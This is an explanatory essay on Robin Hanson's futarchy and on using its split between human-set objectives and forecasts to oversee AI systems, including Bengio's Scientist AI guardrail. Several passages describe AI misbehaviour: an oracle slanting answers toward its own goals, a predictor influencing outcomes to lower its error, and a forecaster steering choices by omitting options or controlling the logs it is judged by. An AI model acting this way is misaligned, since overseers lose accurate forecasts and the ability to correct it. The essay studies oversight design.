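# Futarchy's rule of voting on values and betting on beliefs as a model for AI oversight

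## What is futarchy, and how does its rule work?

Futarchy is a form of government in which elected bodies define a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine which policies are expected to raise it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it in a short manifesto, *Futarchy* (2000), and then in a longer working paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000, revised October 2007). The reference version is his article of the same title in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* (2013). No country has adopted the system. It is relevant to AI oversight because it divides the work between people, who set the objective, and forecasters, who have no authority over that objective and predict which action will serve it best.

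### The problem and the assumptions

Hanson starts with the problem that governments adopt policies some people already know are bad. He attributes much of the enormous difference in wealth between nations to policy, since poor nations, many of them democracies, more often chose policies that hurt almost everyone living there. He argues that some people typically understood those policies well and had good reasons to oppose them beforehand, but their knowledge did not affect the decision. On tariffs and immigration, for instance, policy tends to be closer to public opinion than to the advice of relevant experts. Voters have little incentive to become better informed, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Surveys that Hanson cites found that only 29 percent of American adults could name their congressman.

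Hanson thinks putting experts in charge would not solve this. They might govern for their own benefit, and after a while in office they would no longer be the people who know most. Advisory posts have a similar weakness, because governments often bring in academics to lend authority to a policy they have already picked, according to case studies in the working paper. Hanson wants an institution that draws knowledge from whoever has it, so that nobody has to identify the experts in advance.

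The proposal rests on three assumptions, which Hanson states at the outset. The first is that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information. The second is that speculative markets, where people buy today in the hope of selling at a better price later, are the best general institution we know of for gathering it. The third is that it is possible to tell afterward whether a nation became rich and happy or poor and miserable.

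The assumption about democracy is the hardest to check. Hanson infers it mainly from how much growth differs between countries, and he grants that failures of commitment and coordination also produce bad policy. For example, a government may know that a subsidy is wasteful but keep it because the recipients could bring the government down. He replies that futarchy could accommodate this. Legislators could give extra weight in the welfare measure to outcomes the powerful group wants, and the markets could then be used to find the cheapest way to provide them. That may be right, but it does not show that better information would have prevented the subsidy.

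Hanson requires fairly little precision in measuring welfare. We can know that people in Sweden are on average more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia without being able to tell any particular Ethiopian what to eat for lunch. He also argues that economists who recommend a policy because statistical studies suggest it raises gross domestic product (GDP) should, to be consistent, accept the same recommendation from a market, since traders can read the studies too and have money at stake if the studies are wrong. But futarchy needs a measure fine enough to detect the effect of one policy on one country, which is much smaller than the difference between Sweden and Ethiopia.

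Hanson derives a single rule of government from these assumptions. A proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates that a proposed policy would increase expected national welfare". Most of the remaining design work is defining exactly what this rule means.

### From a bet to a conditional forecast

In a prediction market, people trade assets whose final payment depends on a future fact, so observers can read the price as a forecast. Hanson illustrates this with the 2008 American presidential election. A bank sells a pair of assets for one dollar. One pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and the other pays a dollar if they do not. The bank runs no risk because exactly one will pay. Traders then buy and sell the two assets separately. If the Democratic asset trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70 percent chance of a Democratic victory. A trader who thinks the chance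 is 80 percent expects to make 10 cents on each asset she buys at that price, and her buying pushes the price up towards her estimate.

Betting is supposed to separate the informed from the uninformed. Hanson argues in *Issues In Information Market Design* that people who know little have a reason to stay out, and that those who overrate their knowledge find out by losing money. In ordinary conversation, neither group loses money for being wrong.

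A conditional market adds a stated condition to a bet, and the exchange cancels and refunds every trade if the condition fails. In Hanson's example, people trade an asset that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the trades stand only if Hillary Clinton becomes the party's nominee. Traders therefore need to consider only futures in which she is the nominee, and a price of 60 cents implies about a 60 percent chance that the Democrats win if she is nominated. If D is a Democratic victory and C is Clinton's nomination, the price estimates p(D|C), which by definition equals p(D and C) divided by p(C). A forecast of who will win doesn't tell a party which candidate is strongest, but the party could open one conditional market per contender and compare the prices.

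Markets of roughly this kind have existed for decades. Since 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research, have offered assets whose prices can be combined to estimate each party's vote share against different possible opponents. Hanson notes that in 1996 those prices implied Bob Dole was a weak Republican candidate against Bill Clinton, because traders at every point expected some other Republican to do better. The party didn't have to follow the prices, and it nominated Dole.

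Futarchy uses a decision market, which combines a set of conditional markets, one for each option, with a rule that turns their prices into a decision. The Ethereum Foundation (2014), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, described the version for a yes-or-no decision. One market opens for accepting a proposal and another for rejecting it. When trading ends, the option with the higher average price wins. The exchange reverses all trades in the losing market, and holders in the winning market later receive a payment that depends on the chosen measure of success.

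### A worked example

Suppose a legislature defines a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100, and an exchange issues an asset that pays one cent for each point of the index on a fixed date some years ahead. When someone proposes a bill, the exchange opens two conditional markets in the asset. Trades in the first are cancelled unless the bill becomes law, and trades in the second are cancelled if it does. After a few weeks, the asset trades at 62 cents in the first market and 58 cents in the second.

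A trader might buy one asset at 62 cents in the adoption market. If the bill fails, the exchange returns her 62 cents. If the bill passes and the index ends at 70, she receives 70 cents, a gain of 8 cents. If it passes and the index ends at 55, she loses 7 cents. The person who sold her the asset has the opposite result in each case.

The refund makes the price a conditional forecast. Let q be the chance that the bill passes, v the index value the trader expects if it does, and p the price. Her expected profit from buying is q × (v − p), because she neither gains nor loses if the bill fails. So however likely the bill is to pass, she should buy when v exceeds p and sell when p exceeds v. If she expects the index to reach 66 under the new law, she buys at 62, which pushes the price towards 66.

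Her expected profit does depend on q, however. She expects 2 cents per asset if the bill has an even chance of passing, but only a fifth of a cent if the chance is one in twenty, which may not justify the effort of studying the bill. Hanson concedes that people who correctly favour an unpopular proposal earn little by trading on that view. He suggests that they try the idea on a smaller scale first, or bet on related questions where their insight would also be profitable.

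The two prices estimate expected welfare given the new policy, E[W|N] = 62, and given the status quo, E[W|Q] = 58. Prices fluctuate for trivial reasons, so the new policy's price must exceed the status quo's by a set margin. If that margin is 2 cents, the 4-cent gap is enough and the bill becomes law. The exchange then refunds everyone who traded in the rejection market. If the prices had been 59 and 58, the gap would have been too small and the status quo would have stood.

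Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against a result. Since the bill passed, no one will ever observe the index in a country that rejected it, which leaves the forecast of 58 cents untested. The difference of 4 cents also may not measure what the bill would cause, because its adoption can itself carry information.

### Who does what in the full design

The main job left to elected representatives is to pass bills that define national welfare, set how it is measured and name the agencies responsible. Hanson calls the resulting measure GDP+ because he expects them to start with GDP and improve on it. His simplest candidate is the square root of GDP, averaged over future years with a discount of a few percent a year. The square root makes an extra billion count for less in a year when GDP is already high. Legislators could apply the same formula to separate groups of citizens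 and add the results, which would reward a more equal distribution. They could also include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. Hanson imagines them amending the measure gradually, with each side in the debate pointing to choices that the other side's definition would get wrong.

Agencies that are as independent as possible from the rest of government later measure the results. Hanson would have several of them collect similar data and take the median as the official figure, so that corrupting one agency would achieve little. The agencies would also have to keep publishing values under old definitions while bets on those definitions remained open. These safeguards don't prevent metric gaming, in which a policy raises the number without raising the welfare it is meant to measure.

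Anyone willing to pay a fee could propose a policy. The fee is there because every proposal takes up public attention. The difference between the two market prices doesn't reflect this, since the attention is used whether or not the policy is adopted. As an example of cautious starting rules, Hanson mentions a fee of $100,000, with the proposer getting back ten times that amount if the policy is approved. In the same example, "clearly" means that the price gap is at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, on average over each of two consecutive weeks. The spread is the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

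Hanson adds a second market to guard against mistakes in the legislature's definition of welfare, such as a term that rewards something nobody wanted. Legislators might correct such a mistake too late to stop a harmful law. In the second market, people bet on welfare as the law will define it a year later. If prices there clearly indicate that the proposal would do harm, it fails. A trader who spots a mistake in the current definition can profit by betting that the legislature will fix it.

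Courts keep the vote on values separate from the bets on policies. They may strike down a change to the welfare definition that in effect sets policy. Hanson's example is a term that takes a huge value if the government builds a particular road, which would force traders to predict that building the road raises welfare. Courts may also reject a proposal that substantially and systematically affects how the agencies define or measure welfare, or one that breaches constitutional rights. They settle ambiguities about what an approved policy requires if the proposal does not name someone else to do so.

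Most government decisions are far too small to visibly move a national index. A new stadium will not shift GDP+ by 2 cents in the dollar, or by any amount traders could distinguish from noise. Hanson therefore proposes using the national market to approve general procedures. One procedure might be for the government to build any stadium that traders in a separate market expect to be profitable, or to raise some measure of regional welfare. Traders in the national market would evaluate the procedure once, and traders in the narrower market would evaluate each stadium. Traders could also change the fees and time limits this way, by using a strict basic rule to approve a faster and cheaper one. This is elegant, but it requires somebody to define many more measures well, and each regional or departmental measure has the same difficulties as the national one.

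Each bill competes against the status quo and, once approved, overrides earlier ordinary laws that contradict it. Two incompatible bills could both beat the status quo, and the order in which they were considered would then matter.

Hanson also describes milder versions. In the mildest, anyone may open a decision market on a policy, and officials may consult the prices or ignore them. A stronger version leaves lawmaking with the legislature but blocks a bill if market prices imply that expected welfare is clearly lower with the bill than without it. He also describes uses within single institutions. In a company, traders would exchange shares in two markets, one on the condition that the board dismisses the chief executive by the end of the quarter and the other on the condition that the chief executive stays. If the share price stayed clearly higher in the first market, the company's charter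 would oblige the board to dismiss the chief executive. A central bank could run three markets every week, for raising, lowering and holding interest rates, with a payoff that depends on growth, unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters.

Hanson would begin with these smaller versions. He describes his approach as an engineer's, and says an engineer will gladly work on an idea with a five percent chance of success if the payoff would be thirty times the cost of trying. He asks readers to find the scheme promising enough to test in simulations and laboratories, then in companies and agencies, before anyone tries it in a national constitution.

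### How accurate are the markets?

Futarchy assumes that market prices forecast better than the alternatives. To support this, Hanson collected the direct comparisons available by 2007. Racetrack odds predicted better than racetrack experts, Florida orange juice futures better than government weather forecasts, Academy Award markets better than newspaper columnists, and gas demand markets better than gas demand specialists. Betting markets on American presidential elections came closer to the result than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, internal markets beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 of 8 cases.

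This is a respectable historical record, but the two most quoted figures are weaker evidence than they look. Eight sales forecasts are a very small sample. The 596 polls come from only a handful of presidential elections, so they are far from independent tests, and a poll records what voters say on the day they are asked, while a market price is a forecast of the election result. Hanson also points out that no study had compared markets with academic-style institutions, arguably their most important rival for policy advice.

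Hanson explains why markets might win even though traders share everyone else's prejudices. In the election markets that economists had studied, most traders overrated their favourite candidate. The accuracy came from a minority of traders, the market makers, who posted offers for others to accept. They invested twice as much as other traders and made one sixth as many errors. On this account, a market can be accurate when most of its traders are biased, as long as some well-funded traders are not.

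Later research compares prediction markets with a harder benchmark, statistical models that turn polls into forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tests two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, against such models. Every market-based forecaster was more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential race, and Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races. The markets did worse on the House of Representatives. A trader who trusted the probabilities that FiveThirtyEight, a polling site, gave for control of the House would have earned 32 cents per dollar betting against Kalshi and 40 cents betting against Polymarket. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were also less accurate.

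Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* gives a less favourable picture, based on prices in more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On PredictIt, 93 percent of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, as Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports. Identical contracts also traded at different prices on different exchanges, which should not happen for long if traders are using all the information they have. Higher trading volume did not bring greater accuracy. Polymarket had by far the largest volume, while PredictIt had historically capped each position at $850, according to *Price as Focal Point* (2026). The ranking is only a rough guide to accuracy, because an exchange that lists more close contests will do worse on such a count even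 if its prices are just as good.

The two sets of findings are compatible because prices can beat the models and still be inefficient. Hanson always held that markets should be judged by how they perform against the alternatives. Inefficiency is still a problem for a decision rule with a fixed margin, though. If the price gap between adoption and rejection is 4 cents on one exchange and 1 cent on another, a margin of 2 cents gives opposite answers, so the law has to specify which exchange's prices count.

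The same price can also imply different probabilities in different fields. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) tests this on 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts and finds persistent distortions that differ by field. Political prices are too close to 50 percent, so events priced at 70 percent have tended to happen more often than that. Prices in short-range weather markets are too far from 50 percent. If national welfare prices were distorted like political ones, a real gap of 4 cents might appear as 2 or less, and good proposals would fail to clear the margin.

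It is uncertain how far any of this applies to futarchy. The House districts are the most worrying precedent, since a typical bill would interest fewer traders than a congressional race does. Hanson expects a market with power over an important policy to attract money because of that power. His work on market design also suggests that a sponsor could support quiet markets by subsidising an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade, so anyone with new information can trade on it. Subsidies might well fix the shortage of trading, but they would not supply a track record for the conditional bets that futarchy relies on. In notes on a 2014 conversation with Hanson, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) recorded that most prediction markets up to then had produced unconditional predictions. The election contracts behind the newer studies settle within weeks or months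 on a public result, whereas a bet on GDP+ given a new law would stay open for years and settle on an official's estimate.

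## How would the same rule apply to AI systems and the people who oversee them?

A company that lets an AI system manage its computers has much the same problem as Hanson's legislature. Somebody must say what counts as a good result, and somebody must predict which action would bring it about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) formalizes this arrangement for AI forecasters. For every action a the overseer could take, forecaster i reports a probability p(i,a,o) of each possible outcome o. The overseer has preferences over the outcomes, and a decision rule D turns all the reports into one action. Once the outcome is known, the overseer scores the forecasters on it. This is roughly a decision market without the exchange, and its parts correspond to futarchy's as follows.

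| In futarchy | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Voters and the legislature they elect | Overseers, such as a user, a company's safety staff or a regulator |
| A welfare measure, such as GDP+ | A stated objective, with weights for benefits and harms |
| Speculators | One or more AI forecasters |
| A rule that adopts a bill if its price is clearly higher | A rule that approves or blocks an action |
| Settlement on official statistics | Later measurement of what the action did |

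### An example with two plans

Suppose a company wants to move its records to a new computer system. An AI forecaster estimates that Plan A would save 100 hours of staff time with a 2 percent risk of data loss, and that Plan B would save 60 hours with a 0.2 percent risk. The overseer's objective awards one point per hour saved and subtracts 3,000 points for a data loss. The expected score is the number of hours minus the risk times the penalty:

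- Plan A: 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 40
- Plan B: 60 − 0.002 × 3,000 = 54

The rule picks Plan B. If the overseer instead sets the penalty for data loss at 500 points, Plan A scores 90 and Plan B scores 59, so the rule picks Plan A even though the forecasts are the same.

The overseer doesn't need to know the exact penalty, only whether it is above or below about 2,222 points. At that penalty the plans tie, because the extra risk of 1.8 percentage points times the penalty equals the extra 40 hours. A firm with good copies of everything might be confident that its penalty for a loss should be lower than that, and a hospital might be confident that its penalty should be higher.

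Errors in the forecast can also reverse the choice, and how easily depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 3,000 points, Plan A would win if its true risk were 1.5 percent instead of 2. With a penalty of 500 points, Plan B would win only if Plan A's risk exceeded 8.2 percent. A cautious overseer therefore relies more on an accurate estimate of a small probability, which is difficult to check. If the company used Plan A fifty times at a true risk of 2 percent, it would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no loss.

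In a futarchy, traders would bet on the score, so the legislature would have to set the penalty for data loss before trading began. An AI forecaster can report the hours and the risk separately, so the overseer can apply the weights afterwards and see which weights would change the choice. That seems better for an overseer who is unsure how much a data loss matters, but it also makes it easier for one who already prefers Plan A to pick a penalty that justifies it.

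### Where the match is loose

Traders risk their own money and can profit from each other's mistakes. If a market put the risk of Plan A at 2 percent, an engineer who knew the backups were faulty could bet against the plan. An AI forecaster has no money at stake, and its accuracy depends on its training data and on what the training rewarded. If the overseer relies on a single model, the engineer gains nothing by correcting it and has to persuade somebody that it is wrong, as she would in an organisation without a market.

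Many copies of the same model would not recreate the crowd, because they would all have the same blind spots. Models from different developers might come closer. Competition could also encourage honesty. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, forecasters scored against one another have no incentive to steer the overseer's choice, though a single forecaster may.

An AI forecaster has an advantage over a market on small or unlikely options, because traders have little reason to study them, while a model can be run on any option. An overseer who had to approve thousands of small actions a day could not open a human market on each one, but could get a model's forecast for all of them.

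### Proposals that divide the work this way

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea of restricting a powerful AI system to answering questions, under the name oracle AI. In Hudson's summary, an oracle makes predictions and does not pursue goals autonomously. People would decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. But an oracle with goals of its own could choose answers that serve those goals.

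Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, wants to train a forecaster that never acquires such goals. He calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, contrast it with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Their paper, in a version dated 14 July 2026, describes three stages:

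1. Software sorts the training material. It records most text as a claim that somebody made, and it treats only things like direct measurements, executed computations and proofs as established fact. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should learn that they hold a false belief.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given that material. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs once the evidence has been taken into account.
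3. Ordinary program code, which people can audit, puts questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release the answer or take the proposed action.

The code in the last stage includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much an action would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with abstaining. It blocks the action if the increase exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose the company in the example has a 0.1 percent risk of data loss if it does nothing. Plan B roughly doubles the odds, an increase of 0.69 in natural log-odds. Plan A multiplies them by about 20, an increase of 3.0. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would allow Plan B and block Plan A.

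This resembles Hanson's milder version of futarchy, in which market prices can block a bill but not pass one. The guardrail gives the same result whether the penalty for a data loss is 3,000 points or 500, because it doesn't weigh the harm against the hours saved. With a 500-point penalty, it would block the plan that scores best on the overseer's own objective. Choosing the threshold is therefore a value judgement, as is choosing the penalty.

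People also have to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a normative decision that humans should make. They acknowledge that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one will do because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is partly reassuring because the Predictor would not be trying to exploit gaps in the definition, but the guardrail would not protect against a harm that nobody had included.

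The design differs most from futarchy at settlement, when futarchy pays forecasters according to what happened after the decision. Bengio and colleagues prohibit the equivalent for their Predictor. Developers may not reward a model, or choose between versions of it, based on what followed from deploying its predictions. They may not even select the version with the smallest error after deployment, because a model could reduce its error by influencing the world as well as by understanding it. The overseer would still measure what happened, and developers could add those outcomes to the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

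The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause the specified harm too often even with the guardrail in place. The authors group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. The chance is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger either by a very large amount or in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

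These arguments are about two numbers that nobody has measured in a working system. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse by the people in charge. For example, if the Predictor put Plan A's risk at 0.1 percent because it had too little data on faulty backups, the company could lose its records.

Scientist AI is still mainly a theoretical proposal. The July paper specifies what the sorting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. It had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics Wiblin mentions doubt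 that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, comes closest to applying futarchy's division of labour to AI. In a February 2025 essay, he described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. One version of this is distilled human judgement. An Ethereum Foundation employee explains it in *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100. AI models grade all 1,000, and how closely each model agrees with her on those 100 determines how much its other grades count. In the same post, the employee invites people to enter models in two competitions of this kind, one for allocating money to open-source software projects and one for identifying digital wallets that bots control.

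With this method, people carefully judge only a small sample, which is a realistic amount of work. But futarchy's traders predict a later fact about the world, while the models predict the teacher's verdict, so a model that copies her mistakes will score better than one that corrects them.

Buterin may since have proposed giving AI some of the job of setting goals as well. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, he suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents, trained on their users' past actions, could vote on their behalf in online organisations. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival voting system, so its account may not be neutral. If it is accurate, the proposal would have a model infer a person's values, whereas futarchy leaves people to express their own.

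Hanson has said little about AI oversight. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he imagines a government that reliably achieves any feasible goal it is assigned, and says this would reshape the world even if powerful AI systems arrive soon. Alsop's show notes in *Sovereignty by Markets* also attribute to him the claim that a market can admit traders without checking whether they are human or AI, while a system of one person, one vote cannot skip that check. These remarks concern AI systems that exist alongside futarchy or trade in its markets, and neither is a proposal to oversee an AI system by futarchy's rule.

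None of these schemes settles who the overseers should be, though an honest forecaster's predictions help whoever sets the objective. Hanson has voters elect the legislature and courts check its definition of welfare. In a company, a manager whose own records are not at risk may set the penalty for data loss. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control over AI, and that a technically safe system would not prevent it.

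### Forecasting, proposing and acting

If an AI system writes the list of options as well as forecasting their results, it can influence the decision without making a false forecast, by leaving options out. Suppose a Plan C would save 58 hours at no risk. With a penalty of 3,000 points it would beat both other plans, but the overseer cannot choose it if the system leaves it off the list. Futarchy lets anyone who pays the fee propose a policy. An overseer could similarly invite staff and other AI systems to add plans.

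If the system also carries out the plan, its forecast is partly about its own conduct. The 0.2 percent risk in Plan B depends on how carefully the system copies and checks the files. After a loss, the overseer would have to work out whether the forecast was bad or the system did the work badly. The system might also keep the logs that the overseer uses to count hours and losses, which is a reason to have somebody else do the measuring.

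A forecaster needs very little added to it to become an agent. Bengio explained to Wiblin that a program could query an honest predictor for the probability that each available action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the program then took the action with the highest probability, it would be an agent, even though the predictor had not changed. Bengio said he was working on safety guarantees for such agents. The July paper covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it for other work.

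By the same standard, full futarchy is closer to an agent than to an adviser, because its rule turns the traders' forecast into law without further approval. Only Hanson's mildest version, in which officials may ignore the prices, keeps forecasting separate from action. So to tell whether an AI system "only forecasts", an overseer has to look at how its forecasts are used as well as at the model.

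### Is there room for human feedback?

Jeff Kaufman raised a related puzzle in his blog post *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015). People who worry that a powerful AI system would maximise a flawed measure often favour futarchy, although both cases involve writing down a measure and handing it to an indifferent optimiser. He asked why the AI system should be dangerous and futarchy good.

Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* replied that futarchy can be corrected while it is running. Elected representatives keep revising the measure, the process is public and runs at human speed, and people can refuse to follow a ridiculous result. One argued that a superintelligent AI system would instead receive its values, work out the best strategy and presumably carry it out, leaving no room for human feedback between setting the values and acting on them.

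That objection is serious for a system that acts on its own from a fixed objective, but much weaker for a forecaster whose output a person reads before anything happens. In the example, an overseer who had set the penalty at 500 points would see the rule recommend a plan with a 2 percent risk of data loss. She could decide that her penalty was too low and raise it before approving anything. The best reply to the objection is therefore to have the overseer review each forecast before the system acts, and to let her revise the objective at that point. This works only if she has time to read the forecasts. If the system needs an answer every second, her approval becomes a formality. Buterin seems to have a similar concern. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he warned against "lengthening the feedback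 distance" between humans and AI.

Another commenter would leave the human judgement until the bets are settled. Whoever proposed the goal would decide whether the result met it, and could say no if the result satisfied the wording in some perverse way. This would discourage forecasters from backing perverse strategies, but refusing to pay them would not restore lost records.

Another commenter pointed out that human feedback before the action also has a drawback. If traders expect people to override the market, its prices no longer show what a policy would cause. Suppose the company will cancel Plan A whenever a final inspection finds faulty backups. The exchange refunds all bets on a cancelled plan, so traders consider only the cases that pass inspection, and they might put the risk at 0.5 percent. An overseer who read that as the risk of Plan A and skipped the inspection would be taking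 the full 2 percent risk. An AI forecaster doesn't depend on refunds, so the overseer could ask it for the risk both with and without the inspection.

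## Can values be voted on separately from beliefs?

Every arrangement described so far depends on people stating an objective without waiting for the forecasts. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would change only how democracy aggregates information, not how it aggregates values. For this to work, people must be able to say what they want without knowing how to get it, and to express those wants as a measure that leaves out nothing they value.

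### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), he wrote that futarchy could succeed only very partially and that he would bet against it. He thinks Hanson draws too sharp a line between facts and values, and between facts and the theories used to describe them. Cowen prefers explanations that combine many perspectives, and he suspects Hanson of "seeking a false precision".

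Cowen's short post gives no example of a value that depends on a belief, but GDP, futarchy's proposed starting point for measuring welfare, is one. Hardly anyone wants a high GDP for its own sake. A legislature would include it in the welfare measure because it believes that richer countries are healthier, safer and happier. Traders would then forecast GDP, but no market would test that belief.

Individuals also have difficulty separating values from beliefs. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* gives the example of someone who struggles to weigh evidence against an idea because the idea is their own. On this account, people can separate what they believe from what they like, but doing so takes effort and the result is consistent only locally. That makes separation more plausible for one narrow decision, such as how to move a company's records, than for the welfare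 of a whole nation.

Cowen's other reason is that democracy lets people express themselves and maintains public morale and cohesion. He stresses these benefits more than its ability to find the best policies. Hanson discusses expressive voting in his paper, but as a possible cause of bad policy. He expects that voters limited to values would express their values instead of their beliefs, and he sees no clear reason why this would do more harm. That doesn't answer Cowen, because even if a nation separated values from beliefs perfectly, its citizens could feel less loyalty to laws they had never voted on.

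Hanson replied to Cowen that he had never called the separation easy. The practical question is then how much goes wrong when values and beliefs are not fully separated.

### What a measure leaves out

Hanson is optimistic that even vague values can be written down. If people care about beautiful city centres, for instance, several independent commissions could rank city centres by beauty, and the median ranking could go into the city's welfare measure. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he adds that many values bear on any important policy choice, which complicates every way of making it. This is fair, but a legislator voting on a bill can consider a value without giving it a number.

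Andrew Gelman's *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) points out that if happiness were measured by survey, the answers would become political statements, because someone who opposed the government might report being unhappy as a protest. The survey would then partly measure opinions about policy, which futarchy is supposed to keep out of the vote on values.

A number also omits the reasons behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises representing values as preferences for this reason, and adds that people often decide by asking what suits their role or what their group should do, rather than what benefits them. Suppose a hospital promised its patients that it would keep their records, and therefore sets a high penalty for losing them. If the patients released the hospital from its promise, an AI system that had only the number would have no reason to change its recommendation.

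### Policies that people value for themselves

Hanson's welfare measure can include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so it can accommodate a voter who opposes the death penalty even if it reduces murders. Legislators could subtract five points from the measure for as long as the country kept the death penalty. If traders expected abolition to lower the measure by one point through additional murders, they would still expect a net gain of four points. Hanson would treat basic rights similarly, by counting violations and giving them a large negative weight.

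It is difficult to stop legislators from using such terms for everything. Hanson leaves this to the courts, which would ask whether the case for the policy rests on other measurable outcomes. A judge would therefore still have to separate values from beliefs, for example by deciding whether voters oppose the death penalty in itself or because they think it fails to deter murder. Hanson accepts the risk that judges would be too lenient, since at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy.

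### Weights that rest on a false belief

Hanson's replies are weaker when a weight depends on a false belief. Suppose a legislature gives a large weight to factory jobs because voters believe these jobs keep families together. If the belief is false, traders will still approve policies that create factory jobs but harm things voters care about more.

Hanson suggests that values may change more slowly than beliefs about policy, and that judging values may take less expertise. If both are true, he concludes, the democratic part of futarchy could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures. Neither is true of the weight on factory jobs. Setting it correctly takes expertise about families and employment, and legislators should change it as soon as the evidence changes. The additional market, in which traders bet on welfare as the law will define it a year later, would help only if they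 expected legislators to notice the mistake within that year.

A better remedy is for voters to put the weight on family stability and let traders work out whether factory jobs promote it. Where the final goal is too hard to measure, voters could state their preferences conditionally. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) includes a questionnaire in which participants state which option they prefer if the world is in a given state, and separately how likely that state is. A voter could similarly ask for a high weight on factory jobs if the jobs keep families together and a low one if they don't, but she would have to know that her weight depended on her belief about that effect.

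Another approach is to give voters a reason to become informed. Under the mechanism in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), people predict the result of a majority vote before casting their own votes, and the organiser pays them for accuracy. Every vote counts equally, however good the voter's prediction. But the payments depend on how others vote, so they would probably do little to correct a false belief that almost everyone shares.

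Mixing values and beliefs in a single vote has problems too. Suppose a reform will favour either cities or farms. Ann, who represents a city, gains 30 points if it favours cities and loses 70 if it favours farms. Bob, who represents farmers, has the opposite stakes. Ann thinks the reform has an 80 percent chance of favouring cities, while Bob thinks the chance is 20 percent. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 points, so both vote for it. But whichever side it favours, one of them will gain 30 points and the other will lose 70, a net loss of 40. The example is adapted from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), which calls such agreement spurious unanimity.

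If Ann and Bob instead added up their scores and used a shared forecast, they would reject the reform whatever the forecast was. This conflict between separation and unanimity underlies an older impossibility result, proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979). It applies to groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. If such a group adopts any belief its members all share and never rejects an option they all prefer, its beliefs must be those of a single member.

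Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the result by limiting when a group has to follow a unanimous preference. If members' beliefs conflict, as Ann's and Bob's do, their agreement doesn't bind the group. The group can then average beliefs and values separately. This seems right as a way of making decisions, but a government using it might overrule a policy every citizen supports. Cowen's concern about public morale would be most serious in that case.

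### Weights that change once people see the results

A voter may also be unable to state her weights until she sees what they lead to. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports this among people who were writing criteria for grading the output of large language models. Although they needed criteria to grade the output, they had to grade some of it to find out what their criteria were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Five participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour.

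People's priorities may be steadier than their judgments of particular ideas. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The participants were not told that one idea appeared in both rounds. Their ratings of its overall quality agreed only moderately between rounds (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the average rise of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale could have been due to chance. However, the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility remained stable.

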